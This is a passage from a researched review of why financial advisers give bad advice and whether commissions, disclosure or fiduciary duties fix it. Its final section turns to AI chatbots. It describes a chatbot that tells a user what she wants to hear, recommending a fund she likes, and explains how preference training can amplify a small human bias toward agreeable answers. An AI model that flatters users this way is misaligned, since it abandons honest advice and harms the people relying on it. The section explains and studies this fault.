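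In a simplified version, let q be the chance that the product suits the customer. The salesperson will recommend it whenever

commission > (1 − q) × penalty for an unsuitable sale

Suppose the commission is $300, the penalty for an unsuitable sale is $1,000, and customers' chances of a good match, q, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The salesperson sells to everyone with at least a 70 percent chance of a good match, and 15 percent of sales are unsuitable. After penalties, the salesperson earns an average of $45 for each customer found. If finding a customer takes $180 worth of effort, nobody will do the job. The firm has to raise the commission to $600, so the salesperson sells whenever the chance of a good match is above 40 percent, and 30 percent of sales are unsuitable. If the firm doubled the penalty, it would have to raise the commission to about $850 to keep anyone looking for customers,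 and 21 percent of sales would be unsuitable.

The salesperson in this example is no greedier at $600 than at $300. The firm doesn't want unsuitable sales, but it accepts some because preventing them all would cost too much. The example suggests that advice will be worse where customers are hard to find and penalties are low.

The firm could avoid the conflict by charging customers a flat fee for advice. In *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (2009), Inderst and Ottaviani give two reasons why firms often don't. If customers are naive about the conflict of interest, commissions let the firm take full advantage of them. But commissions can also be part of an efficient arrangement with wary customers, even though the advice will be biased, so a firm's use of commissions doesn't prove that its customers have been fooled.

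If money explains bad advice, the advice should change when advisers' pay changes, and advisers should choose better products for themselves than for their clients. The Indian agents' behaviour fits the first prediction fairly well, since they recommended one product less often when they had to disclose its commission.

### Pleasing: why optimistic clients are worth more

In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) try to explain why people pay for investment help that leaves them, on average, behind the market. They argue that clients are paying for a manager they trust, meaning someone familiar and reassuring who makes them less anxious about taking risk. Trust in this sense is different from confidence that the manager won't steal, or respect for past results. Clients in the model are too anxious to buy even an index fund on their own, so an expensive manager still makes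 them better off than leaving their money in the bank.

The model has two competing managers. If every client trusted both equally, competition would push their fees down to zero. Instead, each client feels more anxious with one than with the other, so the preferred manager can charge

fee = θ ÷ (1 + θ) × R ÷ 2

R is the return the client expects above that of a riskless investment. θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much clients vary in their relative trust in the two managers. The fee is at most a quarter of R.

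This matters for clients' mistakes because R is what the client expects, even if the client is wrong. In an invented example, θ is 1, two funds are equally risky, and the client invests $10,000 for each percentage point of expected return. The fashionable fund will actually earn 4 percent above the riskless rate and the unfashionable one 6 percent.

| | If the client chases returns | If the manager corrects the client |
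|---|---|---|
| Client expects from the fashionable fund | 8% | 4% |
| Client expects from the unfashionable fund | 2% | 6% |
| Money in each fund | $80,000 and $20,000 | $40,000 and $60,000 |
| Fee on each fund | 2% and 0.5% | 1% and 1.5% |
| Manager's yearly income | $1,700 | $1,300 |
| Client's true yearly gain before fees | $4,400 | $5,200 |

Correcting the client would cost the manager $400 a year, even though the client would invest the same total. An enthusiastic client puts more money in the fashionable fund and also accepts a higher fee on it. In a longer version of the model, managers can also attract future clients by performing well. Gennaioli and colleagues find that managers may still pander, because clients who trust a manager are slow to leave for a better one.

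In this model, a client's trust doesn't depend on what the manager says. Managers pander because optimistic clients pay more, not because they are afraid of giving offence.

Some evidence suggests that trust matters. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos had people play a game that showed how trustworthy each potential money manager was, and then choose investments. Participants took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. Previtero and Xing (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, studied about 3,000 Canadian advisers and found that investment performance had no significant effect on their income. Advisers earned more if they had more clients and managed more kinds of account for each one. Previtero and Xing think clients are paying for help with budgeting, tax, retirement planning and the like. If they are right, clients have a better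 reason than flattery to stay with an adviser.

Neither study tested whether advisers pander. Gennaioli and colleagues cite the Boston audit as evidence that they do, but only about one in five advisers in Boston encouraged the clients who were chasing returns.

### Why a correct warning can look like incompetence

Contradicting a client may also damage the adviser's reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) developed this idea for newspapers and broadcasters in *Media Bias and Reputation*. People who don't know the truth will reasonably judge a source to be better informed if its reports agree with what they already believe, so a source that wants a good reputation has a reason to slant its reports toward their beliefs.

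The same reasoning applies to a client who is 80 percent sure that last year's winning funds will beat the market. Suppose half of all advisers are well informed and give the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the rest are guessing and are right half the time. From the client's point of view:

- A well-informed adviser will agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- An adviser who is guessing will agree with a probability of 0.5.
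- If the adviser agrees, the chance that he or she is well informed is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 percent.
- If the adviser disagrees, it is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent.

The warning helps the client somewhat by lowering their confidence in the funds from 80 to 63 percent, but it also makes the adviser look much less competent. This happens even though the client isn't vain and makes no error in the calculation.

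Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when people receive independent evidence of the truth. If the client could find out for certain that the funds were a bad choice, their confidence in the adviser who gave the warning would rise to 64 percent, and their confidence in the one who agreed with them would fall to 17 percent. But investment returns are poor evidence. If good funds beat the market in 55 percent of years and bad ones in 45 percent, a year in which the funds trailed the market would raise the client's confidence in the adviser who gave the warning only from 34 to 36 percent. An adviser may have to wait decades to get credit for a correct warning.

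The theory that advisers give bad advice to please clients would be less plausible if they gave the same advice whatever the client believed, or often contradicted clients at a first meeting. The evidence from the audits is mixed. Some Indian agents adjusted their advice to what the client had heard, but most Boston advisers criticised the client's portfolio within an hour of meeting them.

### Belief: what Canadian advisers bought for themselves

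*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested whether advisers believe their own advice by looking at how they invested their own money, using records from two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. A draft with the same title (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) covers 488,263 clients and 4,407 advisers, of whom 3,276 had a personal account at their firm. The advisers earned commissions on mutual funds, could recommend any company's funds and had no fiduciary duty.

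The figures for fund charges and returns in the table come from the published article and the others from the draft.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Past-year performance rank of the funds they bought (100 is the best) | 60 | 63 |
| Share in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly trading as a share of the account | 32% | 40% |
| Yearly fund charges | 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Yearly return compared with passive benchmarks, after fees | about −3 points | about −3 points |

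A 3 percent shortfall on the median client's C$23,500 is about C$700 a year. Most of the shortfall came from fees, since neither group clearly trailed the benchmarks before fees.

Advisers received commissions on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them than for clients. But the commissions offset only part of the fees. If a fund charges 2.4 percent a year and pays out 1 percent as commission, an adviser who keeps 78 percent of the commission still pays about 1.6 percent.

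The advisers also influenced what their clients bought. Some clients had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, 1 percent of these clients' purchases matched purchases by their future adviser, and afterwards that share more than quadrupled. Client characteristics, such as age and tolerance for risk, explained about 1 percent of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5 percent.

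Linnainmaa and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that advisers buy expensive funds just so they can tell clients "I own this myself". Advisers with more of their own money at stake invested more like their clients. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves had slightly higher fees than the funds that only their clients bought, and advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

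The best test of whether advisers believe their own advice is how they invested after they stopped advising, when they no longer had clients to impress. The draft follows more than 400 former advisers, though fewer than 200 bought funds that allow a before-and-after comparison of fees or returns chasing. The former advisers still had about 99 percent of their money in active funds. Within each type of investment, their funds were as expensive as before, and the average performance rank of the funds they bought fell only from 63 to 58.

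Other professionals don't always treat their clients as they treat themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues point to research on American estate agents, who leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and get higher prices. If the Canadian advisers had privately favoured index funds, their own accounts should have differed from their clients' in a similar way.

The data, though, cover only accounts at the adviser's own firm. The median adviser had C$50,900 there, while 77 percent reported a net worth above C$200,000. Much of the difference may be housing, but some advisers could have held cheap index funds elsewhere. Advisers who kept their accounts after retiring may also have taken advice from a former colleague. Individual advisers resembled their clients only modestly, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.31, so an adviser's own habits explain only a small part of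 what the clients did.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero gave more weight to conflicts of interest in an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015). They reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although most invested much as their clients did. In the published article, they also accept that some advisers may respond to conflicts of interest. They disclose that five financial institutions supplied data and C$55,000 of research funding to Previtero's university. This is a reason for some caution, because the industry would prefer a finding that its advisers are mistaken rather than dishonest.

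### Could commissions have shaped the beliefs?

People who earn a living from active funds have a reason to persuade themselves that the funds are good. Such beliefs could last into retirement, so the former advisers' portfolios can't rule out that pay shaped their beliefs.

The draft therefore also looks at people who were clients of the firms before they became advisers. They already held almost only active funds as clients, and their other habits changed little afterward. The text and the table are inconsistent about whether their returns chasing rose or fell, but the change was only about 3 points on the 100-point scale. These results suggest that advisers didn't learn their habits on the job.

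But it doesn't show that commissions had no influence. Index funds made up only about 1.5 percent of the Canadian fund market, so nearly any fund investor would have looked like a believer in active management. Many of the future advisers had probably learned about investing from an adviser who earned commissions, and some may already have worked at the firm in another job.

Commissions could also determine who remains an adviser without changing anyone's mind. Each year, 98.9 percent of the Canadian advisers with more than 100 clients stayed in business, compared with 81.2 percent of those with five or fewer. Suppose 50 new advisers believe in active funds and survive at the higher rate, while 50 believe in index funds and survive at the lower rate because they don't earn enough to live on. After ten years, 88 percent of the remaining advisers would believe in active funds. All of the remaining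 advisers would be sincere and would invest their own money as they advise their clients to.

Linnainmaa and colleagues recognise that a firm could profit by hiring advisers who sincerely recommend expensive products. They doubt that the firms in their sample did this, because those firms did little more than check that advisers had a licence. But clients could still have favoured such advisers, and higher commissions could have kept them in the job. To find out whether the way advisers are paid changes what they believe, a firm could randomly assign trainees to a salary or a commission and compare their personal investments a few years later.

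### A decision rule for the adviser

A simple rule, similar to the one in the Hong Kong study, brings the three motives together:

value of the advice to the adviser = chance of keeping the client × fee if the client agrees − cost of misleading

The cost of misleading, in penalties or guilt, applies only when advisers recommend something they think is wrong.

Suppose a client with $80,000 wants to buy last year's winners, and the adviser knows this is a mistake. For simplicity, assume the chance of keeping the client equals the probability the client assigns to the adviser being well informed, which was 60 percent when the adviser agreed with the client and 34 percent when the adviser disagreed. Assume also that misleading the client costs the adviser $100. The fees are the first-year amounts from the comparison of pay models at the start, and the hourly adviser collects the fee whether or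 not the client stays.

| How the adviser earns money | Confirms the client's plan | Corrects it with an index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 0.60 × $3,191 − $100 = $1,815 | 0.34 × $0 = $0 |
| 0.96 percent of assets | 0.60 × $768 − $100 = $361 | 0.34 × $768 = $261 |
| Hourly fee | $1,535 − $100 = $1,435 | $1,535 |

Only the hourly adviser does better by correcting the client. The commission adviser would do better that way only if misleading the client cost the adviser more than about $1,900, and the adviser who charges a percentage of assets only if it cost more than about $200.

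The percentage fee looks worse over a longer period. Previtero and Xing found that 8.8 percent of clients left each year, which implies an average relationship of about 11 years. At that rate, a client who stays is worth about $8,700 in percentage fees, and misleading the client would have to cost the adviser about $2,270 before correcting the client paid off. For the commission adviser, who also collects a small yearly commission, the figure would be about $3,100. The incentive to mislead is almost ten times as large under commission as under a percentage fee for an adviser who thinks only about this year, but only about 1.4 times as large for one who thinks about the whole relationship.

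For a client who already owns index funds, the two forms of pay lead to different advice. An adviser paid by commission earns nothing by approving of the funds and $985 by arguing against them, even after accounting for the lower chance of keeping the client. An adviser paid a percentage fee earns $461 by approving of the funds and $161 by arguing against them.

An adviser who sincerely believes in chasing returns would feel that correcting the client, rather than confirming their plan, was misleading them. Paid by the hour, this adviser gains $1,535 by confirming the plan and $1,435 by correcting it. Changing how the client pays will improve the advice only if it gives the adviser a reason to recommend something he or she thinks is wrong.

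### Which explanation fits which finding

| Finding | Best explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Boston advisers argued against index funds in 85 percent of the recorded answers | Money or belief | An adviser trying to please would have approved of the funds |
| Most Boston advisers argued against chasing returns | Honest correction, or money if they wanted a new sale | An adviser trying to please would have encouraged it |
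| Indian agents suggested term insurance more often to clients who had heard it was good | Pleasing | The client's stated need and the commission were the same |
| Indian agents recommended fewer ULIPs once they had to disclose the commission | Money | The new rule didn't make the product any worse |
| Canadian advisers bought expensive active funds for themselves, even after leaving the job | Belief | They no longer had clients to persuade or please |

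There is good evidence that some advisers give bad advice for money and that others believe the bad advice they give, though it comes from different countries and products. The evidence that they do it to please clients is weaker, because the effect in India was small and pleasing the client usually cost the agents little. Even the Boston result on index funds may reflect belief, since the Canadian advisers would probably have given the same advice sincerely.

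Their returns chasing fits the Boston results less well but is compatible with them. Buying funds with an average performance rank of 63 shows a mild preference for recent winners. An adviser with that preference could still object to a client who puts 30 percent of a portfolio into a single sector.

If advisers knowingly give bad advice to earn commissions, changing how they are paid or raising the penalty for bad advice should improve it. If they are afraid of losing clients, it would help more if clients could check the advice against an independent source, or paid for it whether or not they liked it.

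Advisers who sincerely believe in their bad advice will stop giving it only if they change their minds. American government economists estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because many advisers would keep recommending what they buy for themselves. They suggest better education, or licensing rules that screen advisers. But regulators would have to decide what counts as good advice, and stricter entry rules could make advice more expensive. If commissions mainly affect advice by keeping advisers with certain beliefs in business, ending commissions could still help, but only slowly, as advisers with other beliefs became able to earn a living.

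## Can clients, disclosure or legal duties correct the advice?

Fiduciary duties and limits or bans on commissions have better measured results than disclosure or relying on clients to recognise bad advice, although stricter rules have also left some people without an adviser. Knowing how an adviser earns money might help clients recognise bad advice, but those who know little about investing are a weak check, because a confident adviser can persuade them to follow a good strategy or a poor one almost equally well.

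### Would clients notice bad advice?

Auditors in Boston and New York said they would go back to the adviser with their own money after 70 percent of their 456 visits, according to Schoar's slides. Advisers recommended actively managed funds in half of all visits. Even if the auditors were willing to go back after every other visit, they must have been willing to go back after at least 40 percent of the visits in which advisers recommended active funds. The Boston auditors had some training in investing, so ordinary clients might well be less critical. In Australia, too, most clients who received poor advice believed it was good.

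One reason may be that clients judge an adviser early, on the questions they understand. *First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an online experiment that gave participants a financial incentive to choose well between advisers' recommendations. Participants followed an adviser more often if the good advice came before the bad. An adviser could therefore win clients' trust by being right about an easy topic and then mislead them about a hard one.

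The order in which topics come up shouldn't matter to a client who weighs all the evidence equally. In an invented example, a client thinks an adviser is equally likely to be well informed (right 90 percent of the time) or guessing (right half the time). They discuss an easy topic first, where the client knows the answer, and then a hard one, where the client can't tell good advice from bad.

| The client's estimate that the adviser is well informed | Right about the easy topic | Wrong about the easy topic |
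|---|---|---|
| After the easy topic | 64% | 17% |
| After the hard topic, if the client treats unclear advice as no evidence | 64% | 17% |
| After the hard topic, if the client reads unclear advice as confirming the first impression | 76% | 4% |

The clients in the last row have become more certain without learning anything new, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The same researchers modelled it in *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (2018). Agnew, Bateman and colleagues report that almost two thirds of the participants made choices that fit a model of this kind, in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to reinforce what they already believe. First impressions also changed how much clients were willing to pay.

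Bateman cautions in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that the first experiment shows such manipulation is possible, not that advisers practise it. If they do, audits of first meetings may record better advice than clients get later. In their research review *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, Reuter and Schoar (2024) suggest that the wish to build trust may help explain why Boston advisers catered to their clients so much. But most of those advisers criticised the client's portfolio at the first meeting, so they catered less than Reuter and Schoar imply.

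### Can an adviser change a client's mind?

Schoar and Sun (2025) tested how people respond to advice that contradicts their beliefs. They invited people from the Boston area to laboratories at MIT and Harvard in 2012 and obtained 521 usable responses. Participants first ranked seven parts of an investment strategy by importance. They gained points for ranking diversification and low fees near the top, and lost points for ranking stock picking and market timing there. Scores ran from −4 (a strong belief in active investing) to +4 (a strong belief in index investing).

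Each participant then watched a randomly assigned video of four to six minutes, in which an actor playing an adviser recommended one of the two strategies. The researchers wrote the scripts with help from working advisers. In both videos the adviser explained that active funds charge more, but in one the adviser argued that good managers are worth the price, and in the other that nobody can reliably predict the market. Afterwards, participants rated the advice and repeated the ranking.

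People rated advice about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale when it contradicted their beliefs, but the advice still changed their minds. The table shows how far viewers moved, on average, towards the video's advice when it contradicted what they had believed. High literacy means answering at least six of eight finance questions correctly.

| Financial literacy | Active believers who saw the index video | Index believers who saw the active video |
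|---|---|---|
| High | 2.8 points | 0.85 points |
| Low | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |

The more financially literate viewers resisted the case for active funds but accepted the case for index funds. Both cases strongly swayed the less literate viewers, and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the two effects. These viewers also rated both kinds of advice similarly. Such clients would benefit greatly from honest advice, but their ratings would do little to reveal whether they were getting it.

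Confidence made people harder to persuade. Participants who rated their own knowledge one standard deviation above what their test scores implied were swayed about 15 percent less than average. This resistance could preserve correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones. Among the more financially literate viewers who had believed in active investing, the confident ones were less open to advice favoring index funds.

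Participants also picked one of six portfolios, knowing they could win $3,000 invested in their choice. The percentages are the shares of participants who picked an index fund.

| Belief before the video | After the active video | After the index video |
|---|---|---|
| In active investing | 25% | 81% |
| In index investing | 49% | 94% |

These are very large effects for a five-minute video. But the researchers had matched each active portfolio with an index portfolio that had about the same risk and the same past return after fees, so the charts showed no disadvantage to following the active advice. The choices show which strategy people preferred when neither seemed to cost more, but they don't show how much people would pay for an active fund after hearing a good sales pitch.

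The ratings are also relevant to the theory that advisers give bad advice to please their clients. In the earlier calculation based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's idea, a correct warning made a client much less likely to think the adviser was well informed. Schoar and Sun's viewers agreed less with advice that contradicted them, but the contradiction had no detectable effect on how likeable or competent they thought the adviser was. So correcting a client may hurt an adviser's reputation less than that calculation implies, especially if the client knows little about finance.

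Advisers gained little from giving honest advice, though. Viewers who already believed in index investing liked hearing it recommended. But they were no more willing to return to that adviser with their own money than believers in active investing were to return to an adviser who recommended active funds. Schoar and Sun infer that advisers are unlikely to profit from recommending index funds.

The participants were younger and much better educated than the population, and they had volunteered for a study about financial advice. The researchers also measured their beliefs within minutes of the video. A client might not stay persuaded after talking to relatives or reading about this year's best fund.

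### Good advice that hardly anyone used

*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports a field experiment in Germany in which people, unlike the laboratory participants, could ignore the offer of advice. One of the country's largest brokerages offered unbiased investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. About 5 percent, or roughly 400 people, accepted. They hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios became only slightly more efficient.

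Even if half of those 400 had followed the advice fully, the offer would have changed the investments of only one customer in 40. The customers who most needed help were the least likely to get it. *Good Financial Advice*, a short report on the same experiment, says that those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier, more experienced and financially more sophisticated than the others. The advice was free and would have helped the customers who ignored it, so neither its price nor its quality explains why they did.

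The two experiments are compatible, because someone can accept an argument for index funds without ever selling the funds they already own. The German customers already held investments and may have been attached to them, while the Boston participants were choosing what to do with prize money. People who open brokerage accounts may also be unusually keen to make their own decisions. Still, the German result is a reason not to assume that better advice will lead to better portfolios.

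Clients seem to follow advisers partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Stolper and Walter (2018) of a German savings bank that assigned clients to advisers at random. Men were more likely to accept a recommendation if the adviser was male or close to their age, and women were more likely to accept one if the adviser shared their marital or parental status. Advisers who resemble their clients may understand them better, but clients who judge advice by that similarity will often be wrong.

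### Does it help to disclose the commission?

Some of the actors in Schoar and Sun's videos said they earned a flat fee, some said they earned a commission, and others didn't mention their pay. On average, viewers moved 1.7 points towards the advice of a flat-fee adviser, 1.37 points towards that of an adviser who didn't mention pay, and 0.94 points towards that of a commission adviser. Disclosing a commission therefore reduced the adviser's influence by almost a third compared with not mentioning pay.

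Less literate viewers reacted most strongly, which is encouraging because they couldn't judge the advice itself. But clients who discount everything a commission adviser recommends also discount the good advice, so disclosure may lead them to ignore a warning about employer stock as well as a pitch for an expensive fund.

Unlike real advisers, the actors also couldn't change their advice after disclosing how they were paid. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) let advisers do this in a laboratory experiment. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they suggested even higher values, and participants didn't discount the suggestions enough to make up for it. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because the disclosure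 eased their consciences.

To see how disclosure could backfire in this way, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the guesser takes off $1, which makes the guess $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the guesser takes off $3. The guesser is now more sceptical, but the guess is $5 too high.

Later experiments haven't always produced this result. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) is one exception. Guessing the value of coins is also very different from choosing a pension, and a professional adviser may have a reputation to protect. The safer conclusion is that disclosure can't be relied on to improve advice. This also fits the evidence from India, where agents switched to a product whose commission they didn't have to reveal.

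Investors sometimes allow for a conflict of interest they can see. Reuter and Schoar summarise research by Cookson and colleagues (2021) on British websites that sell funds and publish lists of "best buys". Before a ban in 2014, these lists favoured funds from the website's own group and funds that passed more of their revenue to the website. Customers discounted recommendations of in-house funds, but not those influenced by revenue sharing, which they couldn't observe.

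Australia went beyond conflict disclosure in 2013, when it began requiring advisers to send clients a yearly statement of their fees and clients to confirm every two years that they wanted to keep the adviser. Edelen, Fong and Han (2024) found that sophisticated clients tended to leave when they saw the fees more clearly. Less sophisticated clients were much more likely to lose their adviser because they didn't reply to the request to confirm. In this sample, advised clients had done better than people who invested alone, so the clients who dropped out by accident may have been those who most needed to stay.

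Publishing an adviser's past offences might help more than publishing a fee. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied 1.2 million American advisers and found that over 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Firms dismissed about half of the offenders, but other firms hired many of them, typically in areas with more elderly people and fewer graduates. Dimmock and Gerken (2012) used the disclosures that investment advisory firms must file with the SEC to predict fraud. An investor who avoided the 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 percent of the fraud cases. However, few people looking for an adviser will build the statistical model needed to make these predictions.

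### What a fiduciary duty changed

A fiduciary duty puts the burden on the adviser instead of the client. American brokers have traditionally had to meet only a suitability standard, so if three funds all suited a client's age and tolerance for risk, a broker could recommend the one that paid the highest commission.

The Boston researchers' comparison of brokers with fiduciaries was weak because advisers choose which kind of firm to join. Two studies of annuities avoid part of this problem by using changes or differences in the law. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a client's savings and pays them back later, often as an income for life. The value of a variable annuity depends on the investment funds it holds. A fixed index annuity pays interest linked to a stock index and protects the client from falls in the market.

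*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2020) used one large financial company's sales records from all 50 American states to compare states that impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with states that don't. According to Reuter and Schoar's summary, more clients in states with the duty bought fixed index annuities, and the annuities clients bought there had risk-adjusted returns about 0.25 percentage points a year higher, or $200 a year on $80,000.

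These states had 16 percent fewer brokers in the counties along their borders, but the researchers found no difference in the volume of annuity sales. Reuter and Schoar take this as a sign that the duty removed low-quality advice without reducing access. That would be the ideal outcome, since the brokers most likely to leave are those who depended on unsuitable sales. But a company can keep its sales steady by picking up customers from competitors that close, so one seller's figures can't fully show whether fewer people got advice.

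The other study concerns a federal rule to give brokers a fiduciary duty when they advise on retirement savings. The Department of Labor proposed the rule in April 2015 and issued it a year later. An appeals court struck it down in March 2018, before all of it had taken effect, but by then firms had begun to change their sales practices. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found that the market share of fixed index annuities rose from 27 to 47 percent and that risk-adjusted returns rose sharply. They conclude that the rule reduced conflicts of interest in the sale of variable annuities and left investors better off.

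Both studies found that clients got better annuities, which suggests that at least some of the earlier advice was steering. Brokers who sincerely believed in the worse products would have had less reason to drop them when their legal duties changed. Neither study shows that the clients needed an annuity at all. A client who would have been best off with a savings account and an index fund still lost out, even if the broker sold them a better annuity.

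A duty also has to be enforced. In January 2012, US states took over supervision of most medium-sized investment advisers from the SEC. The advisers' fiduciary duty didn't change, but Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) found that the annual rate of complaints against them rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent of the average rate. The increase came mainly from complaints about breaches of fiduciary duty, and it was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources.

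This fits Inderst and Ottaviani's account of misselling, in which an adviser weighs the commission against the expected penalty. A weaker regulator lowers the chance of a penalty, so the same duty deters less. Fiduciary status doesn't guarantee honest pay arrangements either. Boyson (2019) notes that the SEC has fined many firms registered as both brokers and investment advisers for collecting commissions on funds in accounts that already charged a percentage fee.

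### What happened when regulators restricted commissions

The clearest measured benefit of a ban comes from the British websites. After they could no longer share the funds' revenue, their recommendations improved and investors' fees fell by at least 0.26 percentage points, compared with an average fee of 1.58% over the whole period. A customer with $80,000 would save about $208 a year. But these customers chose their own funds from a list, and advisers who meet clients in person may have responded differently.

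For those advisers, Britain's ban at the end of 2012 came with stricter qualifications, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to about 31,000 by January 2014. Early studies for the regulator suggested only modest falls in the number of households with an adviser and modest increases in the cost of advice. Nearly a quarter of advisers could leave while a smaller share of clients lost advice, because some advisers had few clients and others could take on more.

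Other restrictions produced very different results, depending on how else the seller could make money:

- **Switzerland:** a court ruling stopped some banks from keeping payments from fund companies. Schaub and Straumann (2022) found that the banks then favoured their own funds and other in-house products. Clients' returns after fees fell, especially among those who knew least about finance.
- **India:** the regulator banned an upfront charge that funds used to pay brokers. Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017) found no difference in how sales changed between funds that had charged a lot and funds that had charged little. They suspect that fund companies simply found other ways to pay.
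- **Israel:** banks sold nearly all mutual funds and couldn't pay their advisers according to sales. When the commission on share funds fell in 2013, Sokolinski (2023) found that the funds cut their fees by the full amount.

The Swiss banks could replace the lost income by selling their own products, so after the ban they steered clients toward those instead. The Israeli advisers, by contrast, had no personal stake in which fund a client bought, and a lower commission directly lowered the price. A rule that removes one payment will do little good if the seller can easily switch to another.

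Reuter and Schoar point out that if most bad advice comes from advisers' mistaken beliefs, as the Canadian evidence suggests, rules against conflicts of interest could raise the proportion of advisers who hold such beliefs. This would happen if the rules mainly drove out advisers who knowingly give bad advice.

### When losing the adviser costs more than keeping one

In 2001, regulators in five of Canada's ten provinces set stricter requirements for advisers who sold mutual funds. Linnainmaa and his co-authors estimate that the share of households with an adviser fell by 3 percentage points from 35 percent, a drop of about one client in twelve. The share that owned any mutual funds fell by 2.3 points, which suggests that most of the households that went without an adviser also went without funds.

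As a rough calculation, suppose 100 clients have $80,000 each, and a ban saves those who keep an adviser $208 a year, as on the British websites. Suppose also that those who lose their adviser keep everything in cash and give up $3,200 a year in expected return, the earlier estimate for the Boston cash clients. The group then loses from the ban if more than six clients go without advice. If the ban instead saves each remaining client $800 a year, or 1% of their money, the group loses only if more than 20 do.

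The calculation probably overstates the loss, because part of the $3,200 is a reward for taking risk, and many people who lose an adviser will keep the funds they already own. But it shows that if even a few clients stop investing, their losses can outweigh a small saving for the rest.

What people do without an adviser depends on the alternatives available to them. Chalmers and Reuter (2020) studied a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon. Among people likely to want a broker, those who used one took much more stock-market risk than those who didn't, partly because many of those without a broker left their money in the plan's default, a money market fund that behaves much like cash. For people likely to want a broker, a conflicted one may have been better than none.

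The plan later offered new members a default: a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares when the client is young and moves gradually into bonds as retirement approaches. The brokers' clients had taken about as much market risk as they would have in these funds, but the funds earned significantly more after fees and adjusting for risk. With this cheap, sensible default, employees no longer needed a broker to get into the stock market. Unlike the offer at the German brokerage, the default also reached people who would never have asked for advice.

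Rules on advice differ widely between countries. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands ban commissions on most investment advice. The European Commission proposed only a partial ban in 2023, and the European Parliament and member governments removed it from their versions the following year. In the United States, an SEC rule has required brokers since 2020 to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but they may still earn commissions. In 2024, the Department of Labor issued a rule to widen the fiduciary duty, but courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect. Britain has also tried to reach people who don't pay for advice. Its "targeted support" scheme, which the FCA scheduled to start in April 2026, lets firms suggest products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without advising them individually.

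## Do AI advisers with nothing to sell correct their users' mistakes?

People who can't afford an adviser can now ask a chatbot. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain reported using AI for financial guidance. In recent tests, general-purpose chatbots that earn no commission on the funds they name mostly recommended diversified funds and sensible savings. They also talked people out of misconceptions when researchers told them to, but were much less reliable at correcting mistakes without that instruction.

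A chatbot with nothing to sell can still give bad advice in at least three ways. Suppose a user needs her money back in three years and says she wants to buy last year's best-performing technology fund.

- **Agreeing with the user:** the chatbot recommends the fund because she likes it, and would have suggested something else if she hadn't mentioned it.
- **Repeating errors from its training data:** it recommends technology shares to everyone, because much of what people write about investing is about them.
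- **Ignoring her circumstances:** it recommends a cheap stock index fund, which is good advice for many people but not for someone who needs the money so soon.

Only the first is sycophancy. The second resembles the sincere errors of the Canadian advisers, who bought for themselves the same investments they sold to clients. Researchers can tell the two faults apart only by varying the user's belief and circumstances separately, and few studies have done so.

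### How ratings can teach a chatbot to agree

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing (pre-training), then learns to imitate examples of good answers (instruction tuning). Preference training usually follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score that predicts which one people would pick.
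3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

If people are slightly more likely to pick answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score. The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). According to *PARROT* (2025), a later test of sycophancy, the 2023 paper analysed about 15,000 choices and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being picked by about 6 percent.

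Training can magnify a preference as small as this. In the standard theory, if training runs to completion,

odds of agreeing = earlier odds of agreeing × e^(score gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose people pick the agreeable answer 56 percent of the time. The score gap is then ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.24. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 62 percent of the time if β is 0.5, and 92 percent of the time if β is 0.1.

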